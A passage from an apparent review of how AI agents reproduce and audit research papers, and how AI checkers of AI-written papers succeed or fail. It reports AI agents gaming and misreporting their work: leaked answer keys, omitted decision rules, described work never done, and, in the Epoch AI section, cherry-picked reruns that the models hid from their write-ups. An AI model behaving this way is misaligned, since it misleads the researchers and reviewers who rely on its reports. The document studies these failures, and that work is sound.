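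A blunter prompt told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis. It raised the share of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. A careful analyst decides in advance what will count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and statistically significant. Under the blunter prompt, Claude Code left out such a rule rather than loosening it.

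A reproduction check that compares only the numbers would miss this. It is probably safest to fix the rule before the agent starts and have an ordinary program apply it to the estimates. It also seems wise to withhold the published results from the agent until it has finished.

### With the data but no code

Kohler and colleagues' agents had to write the analysis themselves from a description of the methods. The study used 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced with the original code. The team tested seven combinations of a language model and a scaffold, the software through which the model reads files and runs commands.

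The best combination, GPT-5.4 with a scaffold called OpenCode, produced coefficients with the same sign as the published ones 91% of the time. The worst did so 78% of the time, and always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. These figures exclude coefficients that an agent never produced. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 produced 81% of the full set, so it got the right sign for about three-quarters of the set.

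More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients also fell within the original 95% confidence interval, the range of values statistically compatible with the published estimate. This test can be lenient when the interval is wide. In the childcare paper, an estimate of 15 points with a p-value of 0.02 has an interval from roughly 2 to 28 points. An agent that found an effect of 4 points would pass, though few readers would consider the two results the same. On the stricter letter-grade scale, the best agents reproduced a little over a fifth of tables almost exactly, and more than 60% to within 20% on average.

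Wrong numbers most often arose because the paper left out or misdescribed something the code did. The reproducing agent's own mistakes were the second most common cause, and missing data also accounted for a substantial share. This breakdown is plausible, but a language model classified the causes, and the first two aren't clearly distinct. For example, the agent that took Democrats to be party 100 was following an incomplete paper, but the OpenCode agent correctly chose 200 after reading the same description.

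In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues tested how much such omissions matter. They asked agents to reproduce 72 estimates from a 2014 paper on the same subject, and varied how much they told the agents about that paper.

| | Exact match: Claude Code | Codex | Same sign and significance: Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods only | Below 1% | 1.1% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| Statistical model and results | Below 1% | 39.4% | Above 91% | Above 91% |
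| Model, results and original code | 100% | 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

Without the code, the agents usually reached the same conclusion but with different numbers. Most of the mismatches the team examined came from four choices that the paper and its supplement never mention. One was how to treat people whose income was recorded as 999,996, a value that meant they had not answered. Different reasonable choices changed the sample size by up to about 1,000 people.

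An agent's results can also vary when it rebuilds the same paper more than once. Kohler and colleagues had two agents rebuild 20 papers three times each. The grades for more than 80% of the tables varied by no more than one letter, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. One failed attempt to rebuild a number is therefore weak evidence against it. Several attempts whose results match each other but not the paper would be much stronger evidence, although agents running on the same model may all make the same wrong guess.

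### With new data, or from scratch

Finding new data can be the hardest part of a replication. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 19 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. For each claim, the agent first extracts the details of the original study and searches the web for a suitable new dataset. It then plans and runs the analysis on data the benchmark supplies, so a failed search doesn't end the test. Finally, it decides whether the result meets criteria the human team set in advance.

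The agents were good at designing and running the analyses but struggled to find the data. For the childcare paper, an agent could analyse a second subsidy competently but might not find where another country publishes its employment figures.

ReplicatorBench also includes claims that failed to replicate, which most reproduction benchmarks leave out. If a benchmark contains only sound results, an agent could score well by always reporting success. In ReplicatorBench, 14 of the 19 claims held up, so that strategy would still be right 74% of the time. The other five are too few to show how reliably an agent recognises a failed claim.

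In machine learning, where much of the data is public, the usual test is to rebuild the whole project. PaperBench, from 2025, tested whether agents could do this for 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and divided the work into 8,316 graded tasks. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the best agent scored 27%. Human experts scored only 41% under comparable conditions, which suggests that an agent's low score reflects the difficulty of the work as much as the agent's ability.

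Agents have improved since then, partly because developers now train them for this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Replica, a large collection of replication tasks, and Faraday, an agent trained on them. A second model grades each attempt against an automatically written checklist, and its grades agree with human assessors' grades. Faraday has 27 billion parameters, which is small for a leading model, and uses other coding agents as tools. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it had not seen in training.

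### What failure and success can mean

"Failed to reproduce" covers several quite different situations, and only some of them count against the paper's claim.

| What went wrong | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| A data file, or a model the study relied on, is no longer available | Nobody can test it this way |
| The software has changed since publication | Nothing, and someone can often repair the code |
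| The agent made a mistake or ran out of computing power | Nothing |
| The paper leaves out a step | It may be right, but others can't rebuild it from the text |
| The paper describes something different from what the code does | The paper misreports the study, and the result may not support the claim |
| The analysis runs as described and gives a different answer | The claim may well be wrong |

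*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, offers the best evidence of how common some of these are. They built an agent called AuditOwl that compares each claim in a paper with the code behind it, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen papers. In the 87 papers with released code, AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code and mismatches between the paper and the code. In 8% of cases, it could find code that produced every result it tried to trace.

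The reports seem reliable. Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of them and considered only 1.7% incorrect, and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial. Their precision is far higher than that of most literature scans, probably because each report points to a specific place in the paper and the code, and a second agent had already tried to refute it. About half also came with a small program that tests the discrepancy. For claims that code was missing, the judges still had to trust AuditOwl, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of code appears nowhere in a large project.

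A successful rerun rules out copying mistakes and results that the code never produced. In the immigration study, even the agents with full access to the original code could not match one entry in the 2014 paper, because the paper printed two significance stars where its own rule called for one. But a rerun cannot show that the data were genuine or the method sound, as the childcare paper illustrates.

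A successful rebuild is stronger evidence than a successful rerun because the new code doesn't inherit errors in the old code, such as the twelve dropped states. But it will still repeat any mistake in the method the paper describes, and it starts from the same data file.

Success also depends on which results the agent tries to match, and an agent that picks its own targets can reach a perfect score by picking easy ones. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* summarises an experiment in which a coding agent turned four papers into lists of targets and worked through each paper several times. All 158 targets in the twelve runs were recorded as matched, but the agent divided the same paper into different targets on different runs, and how closely it reproduced the numbers also varied.

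### Two audits of ICML 2026

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, announced that its agent had audited all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at that year's ICML, the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions. The agent downloaded the code, data and models, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agent confirmed more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

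程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same counts for a smaller group, the 92 papers with at least five claims to check, and describes the remaining 58 as impossible to reproduce. That description is too strong because the agent could have confirmed up to 40% of the claims in any of the 58, and an unconfirmed claim may be one it never managed to test.

Computing power was a large part of the problem. SAI estimated that fully rerunning a paper would cost a median of about $8,900. The estimate was more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims confirmed. Leaving out experiments that the agent lacked the hardware to run, stopped early or never started raises this to between 42% and 50%.

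The rest of the shortfall had many causes, including missing files, broken software and results that did not match. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun their experiments. A few cases look more serious. The main advantage claimed in one paper was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another paper included a table of scores from a judging model that appeared nowhere in the code.

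People had screened the social science folders before Claude Code scored 93.4% on them, and those analyses needed far less computing. The higher score therefore doesn't show that these machine learning papers are unusually bad. A fairer comparison would run SAI's agent on machine learning papers that people have already reproduced, to see how often it fails when the paper is sound. Without that test, the audit shows how little an agent could confirm from the released materials, but not how many of the claims are false.

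#### A contest to reproduce the whole conference

The company Hugging Face and the research site alphaXiv held a contest to reproduce papers from the rest of the conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for the participants' agents, told them to identify a paper's main claims, test each one and record the work in a public logbook. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people took part over 19 days and that their agents produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

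A language model judged every logbook. It found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or disputed claim in 23%. It judged 266 papers, or about 12%, to be fully reproduced. Many other cases were inconclusive because the authors had not released what was needed or the agents had tested the claim only on a small scale.

Some of the faults were real and would have been hard to find by reading. They included a flawed theorem about robustness, a training objective in the code that differed from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by the filler symbols that pad texts to equal length. Several authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections. But on review, some of the supposed falsifications turned out to be wrong.

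The contest rewarded quantity. Hugging Face's rules gave two points for each claim fully reproduced or falsified and one for each claim tested at small scale. Participants could replace an expensive commercial model with a similar open one and still earn full marks. The runner-up, who goes by ProCreations, had 352 logbooks judged, or more than 18 per day of the contest.

At that pace, a logbook may involve little reproduction. One *Reproducibility logbook* marks the claim that a new way of mixing training data beats random mixing as verified, because the differences in the paper's table add up correctly. The agent did not run the training. This is close to a text-only check, and it would give the same result if the table were made up. The participant chose the label, and the contest's judge may not have accepted it.

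A reader who replied to ProCreations on Hugging Face's forum reanalysed the contest's public data and found 405 claims that the same judge model, GLM-5.2, had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Other participants had verified 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsified claims.

One mathematical result was supposed to hold for a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 and found that the result failed there. Another participant's agent tested four smaller values, found that the result held, and attributed a near miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because the evidence in each supported its conclusion. Both received two points, although the first agent had run the better test, since a single exception refutes a general claim.

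## When AI systems check papers written by AI systems

AI-written papers are in one respect easier to check than most human-written ones. The agent worked on a computer, so its code, result files and often a log of every step still exist. In 2026, several studies gave checkers these records along with the paper, and many of the faults the checkers found were impossible to see in the paper alone.

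### An agent-run journal

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first conference at which AI agents were both the main authors and the main reviewers. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research site alphaXiv then led a much larger trial, *A Society of AI Scientists*, whose results came out in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the trial.

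For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. About two-thirds of them ran on Claude models. People chose the topics and set up the computing, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on fairly small open-weight language models, so that others could check the results by running code. They also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

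Some of the agents' habits were better than those of many human researchers. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were willing to publish negative results. When other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

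In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as its editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text. Their results on 16 flawed drafts and corrected versions of the same drafts show that reviews based on text alone can be of little use.

| | Referees raised the objection | They did not |
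|---|---|---|
| 16 flawed drafts | 11 | 5 |
| 16 corrected versions | 10 | 6 |

The referees' recall of 11 in 16 (69%) compares respectably with the results for human reviewers, but they made the same objection almost as often after the authors had corrected the flaw. If an editor received equal numbers of flawed and corrected drafts, only 52% of the objections would concern a flawed one, barely better than chance.

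The corrected versions stated the limitation, but the referees still objected to it. The agent editor wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Some of the ten repeated objections may have been fair, since a weakness can still matter after it is disclosed. But the editor needed to know which drafts still had the original fault, and the reviews barely helped with that. Sixteen pairs are too few to give precise rates.

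A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the authors had deposited, to see whether each paper's main conclusion still held.

| Referees' grading | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' grading was informative but unreliable. Major criticisms were more than twice as likely as others to overturn a result, but half of them did not overturn one. An author who answered only the major criticisms would have missed nearly a quarter of those that overturned a result. These figures are valid only if each script fairly tested its criticism. They also count criticisms, not papers, and several criticisms may have applied to the same paper.

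### The leaked answers

The journal made its best catch by accident. The referee panel stopped work when its credit ran out, so the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

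A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked to the system being tested. The agent withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A referee who read that paper would have seen a high score and a sensible description of how the agent had obtained it. Rerunning the code would only have produced the same number, as with the made-up employment file in the childcare case. The agent settled the matter by running the code again with the leak removed, which it could do only after reading the code closely enough to find the leak.

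The agents were much worse at interpreting numbers than at computing them. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated it as proof that no effect existed. Suppose the childcare paper had estimated an effect of 4 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 11. The data would be compatible with both no effect and a large one, so an abstract stating that the subsidy does nothing would be wrong. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

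Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) led with the finding that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. This finding comes from a comparison of 202 agent papers with matched human preprints. The agent papers scored about two points out of ten higher on rigour and on keeping claims in line with the evidence, while the human papers scored slightly higher on novelty and significance.

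The finding on rigour is weakly supported. The raters were two Gemini models that read only the text, and the same project found that all 21 text-only judging set-ups it tested failed a simple sanity check involving scrambled text. The high marks for careful claims are also hard to reconcile with the 68% of null-result abstracts that overclaimed. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

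### Judging 135 papers with their logs

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave the checker the code and logs from the start. For the study, ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up, for a total of 135. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted each one up to five times so it could review and improve its work.

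The scientists also set three conditions that a good follow-up must meet, and the agents knew them in advance. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra assessed each condition independently by answering specific questions about each paper, its code and its logs. It answered every question four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable.

| Condition | What it requires | Papers that passed every question |
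|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The paper gives a true account of the work in the code and logs | 21 of 135 |
| Completeness | The agent has supplied all the required files and records | 1 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | The work meets the standard that the scientist set | 0 of 135 |

The standard is strict because a paper fails if it fails a single question. If passing 90% of the questions is enough, 31 papers pass on integrity and 12 on sufficiency. All 31 integrity passes come from three of the nine agents, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models seem to do better. Under the strict standard, though, all of their papers still fail at least one of the three conditions.

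Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their code, 85 had numbers that contradicted the recorded results, and 68 described work that the agent had never done. Many had more than one of these faults. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as if the code had computed them.

The agents could have caught such faults themselves. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too easy on its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. Because this program took its list of experiments from the first, it reported 41 of 41 complete and could not detect that four planned experiments were missing.

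#### How scientists checked the judge

To check the AI judge as well, Lee and colleagues sent the scientists three AI-written follow-ups to each original paper, without revealing which agent had written which. The scientists answered three questions about each follow-up. The team split the answers into separate points, then checked whether the judge's questions covered each point and whether its verdict agreed with the scientists'.

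| What the scientists assessed | Points they made | Covered by the judge's questions | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Its main weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Its quality and impact beside the original | 73 | 75% | 64% |

This is good evidence that the judge can apply a standard that a scientist has spelled out, but weaker evidence that it shares a scientist's wider sense of quality. No paper in the benchmark fully met its scientist's standard, so the agreement in the first row does not show that the judge would recognise one that did. The three questions were about the science, so there is no comparable check on the integrity verdicts and the 114 failures.

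Another reason to want one is that GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again with the same questions. It ranked the developers in the same order, with OpenAI's agents ahead of Anthropic's own, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking. But it passed twice as many papers as GPT-6 Astra did, so the figure of 21 depends a good deal on the judge. The broad finding that most of the papers misreport something seems more reliable.

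### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

To test whether the agents had made their results up, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The rest were not in the files, though the agent may have computed some of them without saving them.

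In the childcare case, suppose the system runs its regression several times. With year effects included, it estimates that the subsidy raises employment by 6 points. Without them, the estimate is 15 points, because employment was rising everywhere. The paper describes the first regression but reports the result of the second. A reader sees a plausible number in a properly labelled table, and if the abstract repeats it, the paper is consistent. The number came from the wrong run, but nothing in the paper shows which run produced it.

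An automatic search of the agent's files for each printed number misses most misattributed numbers because, like the 15, they do appear in the files. In the labelled sample, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program, with no language model in it, that also checks the words around a number.

1. It takes each number from the paper, along with the words in the same sentence or the labels of the same table cell.
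2. It searches the result files for values that round to that number.
3. It scores how well the label on each of these values fits the words in the paper. If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words labelling the value in the file, then

 score = (words in both *C* and *E*) ÷ √(words in *C* or *E* × words in *C*)

4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
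5. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as well.

One paper gave an entropy as 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in a result file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. The people who labelled the numbers agreed that it came from the wrong source.

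Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it considered, and most of the rest were also correctly attributed. Certification is therefore strong evidence that a number is correctly attributed. A person should check the uncertified numbers before treating them as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised more of the correctly attributed numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The program checks only where a number came from, so a certified number can still come from a bad experiment.

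### Write-ups that experts rejected

Epoch AI, a research group, found a kind of misreporting that even this program would miss. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training language models. The group compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

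Both models nevertheless reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both models recognized this in their logs. Fable 5 described its reruns there as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted Sol's reruns entirely.

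Even if every number in such a report is genuine and correctly labelled, readers can't tell how many attempts were made without a full log of the runs. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. An expert might have noticed this from the text, but the logs made it plain because the models' reasoning showed which earlier work they had drawn on.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found weak research but no such deception. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The original authors graded the agent's two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which the grader called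 a "huge leap".

AI referees reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the same faults as the experts. But they listed the fatal ones, such as hand-picked test cases, among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient referee, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They answered basic objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to change the experiment. They were using disclosure as a substitute for fixing weaknesses, whereas in the agent-run journal the problem was that referees failed to give authors credit for disclosing them.

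The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It may have judged well, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and the sample was only two papers.

Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments. Yet the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity test on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. This is probably partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate distortion, while the integrity test also fails a paper for a careless mismatch with the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that papers almost never failed the questions about outright cheating, and that failures were concentrated in questions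 about whether the paper matched the work. Carelessness therefore seems to be the more common problem, although the reruns in Epoch AI's test were not careless.

### Where each fault can be found

Some typical faults of AI-written papers are visible in the text. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 390 AI-written papers with human-written ones on the same problems. The AI-written papers more often made claims without building up to them, repeated earlier sections, cited work without relating it to anything, and gave tables of results without a concrete example. A score based on six such patterns picked out the AI-written paper in 85.9% of the pairs.

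AI referees that read the whole paper did much worse. All the human papers had been accepted at leading venues, so a good referee should usually have rated them higher. The best AI referee did so in only 68.5% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A text-only check can therefore miss faults that are visible in the text, and there are other faults it cannot detect at all.

| Fault | What a checker needs | Would simply rerunning the code reveal it? |
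|---|---|---|
| A null result presented as proof of no effect | The paper | No |
| A thin argument, or little that is new | The paper and earlier work | No |
| A method that differs from the one described | The paper and the code | No, because the code would run as before |
| Test answers leaked into the experiment | The code and the data | No |
| A real number from the wrong experiment | The result files | Only if the output shows which run gave which number |
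| A technical failure taken for a finding | The raw output | Possibly, if the failure does not recur |
| The best of many runs reported as typical | A log of every run | Possibly, since a new run would tend to score lower |
| Work that the agent never did | The code and the logs | Yes, if the code for it is missing |

A referee who has just the paper can detect only the faults in the first two rows. Several of the other faults come from code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, so a checker has to read the code as well as run it.

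Some developers have begun to use reviewers from other model families to check AI-written papers. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer from a different model family reruns each study from its records before the author agent revises the paper. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that tries to draw its review panels from several model families. Both designs assume that a checker from another family will make different mistakes from the author.

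This kind of check also depends on the author agent keeping proper records and handing them over. The instructions for agents in *Into the Unknown* listed what to supply, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation and a training log for each run. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate.

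## Why agreement means less when checkers share mistakes

The benefit of adding a checker from another model family depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first checker's. This correlation, *r*, is 0 when the two checkers' failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail on the same items. Much of the theory comes from earlier work on juries, safety-critical software and scientific evidence.

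### Two checkers

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *q* of the errors in a set of papers. The share that both miss is

*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared failings. If *q* is 0.2 and the failures are unrelated, both checkers miss 4% of the errors. If *r* is 0.5, they both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. If *r* is 1, they both miss 20%, and the second checker catches no errors that the first missed.

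An editor will want to know how likely a paper is to be flawed after both checkers have passed it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers are flawed, and each checker passes 20% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

1. One checker passes 40 flawed papers and 720 sound ones, so 40 of the 760 passed papers (5.3%) are flawed.
2. Two unrelated checkers both pass 4% of the flawed papers, which is 8. They both pass 0.9² = 81% of the sound ones, which is 648. That leaves 8 flawed papers in 656, or 1.2%.
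3. If *r* is 0.5 for misses and for false alarms, both checkers pass 12% of the flawed papers, which is 24. They both pass 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 85.5% of the sound ones, which is 684. That leaves 24 flawed papers in 708, or 3.4%.

At an illustrative *r* of 0.5, the second check still helps, but it removes less than half of the remaining risk, whereas an unrelated check would remove more than three-quarters.

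Agreement that a paper is flawed loses value in the same way. With these numbers, a paper that one checker flags has a 67% chance of being flawed. If a second checker also flags it, the chance rises to 94% when the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, but only to 77% when *r* is 0.5. Literature scans often use a second model to confirm the first one's flags, but this check will let through many of the false alarms that both models are prone to.

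### Larger panels

Suppose *n* checkers each score a paper and an editor averages the scores. If every score has variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*, the average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. An average of *m* unrelated scores would have variance *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checkers:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Checkers | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
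|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The last row is 1 ÷ *r*, the upper limit no matter how many checkers are added. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that, for estimates in general, a set of related sources provides as much information as a smaller number of unrelated ones, and that the value of each added source can fall very quickly.

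The formula is exact for averages of scores but only a rough guide when each checker simply passes or flags a paper, because the correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't determine how often every checker in a larger panel misses the same error. Here are two invented sets of errors in which each checker misses 20% of the errors and *r* is 0.5.

- **Hard errors.** Every checker finds two-thirds of the errors. Each has a 60% chance of missing any of the others.
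- **Invisible errors.** No checker can find one-ninth of the errors. Each has a 10% chance of missing any of the others.

| Checkers | All miss, failures unrelated | All miss, hard errors | All miss, invisible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.2% | 11.1% |

Ten checkers together find nearly all the hard errors, but they are barely better than two at finding the invisible ones. The made-up employment data in the childcare case would be an invisible error for a panel of text-only referees. Researchers could not tell these situations apart by testing only two checkers.

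### Condorcet's theorem and the premise that fails

An editor who acts on every flag from a large panel will get too many false alarms. If ten unrelated checkers each have a 10% false alarm rate, 65% of sound papers will get at least one flag. A majority vote avoids this problem, and a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 seems to guarantee that it will work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem in modern form. A group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. The majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 80% of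 the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of eleven 99%.

The premise that usually fails is independence. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake if they share evidence, concepts or methods. If the software that extracts a paper's text drops a square root sign, as happened in Bianchi and colleagues' scan, any number of AI referees could read that text separately and all report the same nonexistent error.

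A majority vote is more likely than a single checker to miss the hard errors above. Each checker misses a hard error 60% of the time, so most of a panel will usually miss it. A majority vote of three checkers misses 21.6% of all errors, compared with 20% for a single checker, and the share rises towards one-third as the panel grows.

Applying the theorem to one kind of case at a time does not rescue it. Among the hard errors alone, the checkers' failures are unrelated, so independence holds, but each checker is wrong more often than right, so the competence premise fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) start from premises they consider defensible and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

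### Why separate work still fails together

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software safer by writing several versions of it. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method was expensive, so engineers mostly used it for safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls and railway signals. People have begun experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

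The method's supporters hoped that teams who worked separately would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally won't, even if the teams have no contact at all. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let *θ* be the share of them whose program would fail on a given input. If two of these people work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is *θ*². Averaging over all the inputs gives

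chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs fail independently only in that case. When some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the hard-error case, *θ* is 0 for two-thirds of the errors and 0.6 for the rest, so its average is 0.2 and its variance is 0.08. The formula then gives a 0.04 + 0.08 = 12% chance that both checkers miss an error, the same as before. Dividing the variance by *q*(1 − *q*) gives *r*, here 0.08 ÷ 0.16 = 0.5. Checkers can therefore have a correlation of 0.5 just because some errors are harder than others for all of them, even if no checker copies another or inherits its habits.

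*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the effect with a small invented example. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.0034% of inputs. But the failures are concentrated on a few hard inputs, so both programs fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.58% to 64%.

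Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this could affect a voting system. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they assumed a distribution that seemed reasonable to them, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Under that assumption, a majority vote among five programs cut failures about 100-fold, whereas independent failures would have allowed a cut of more than 100,000-fold. Under another assumed distribution, the system worked best with seven programs and got worse with more. They also doubted that a single correlation figure could capture how a whole group of programs fails, a problem that the hard and invisible errors illustrate.

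### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

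Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the cases, eight of the 27 failed.

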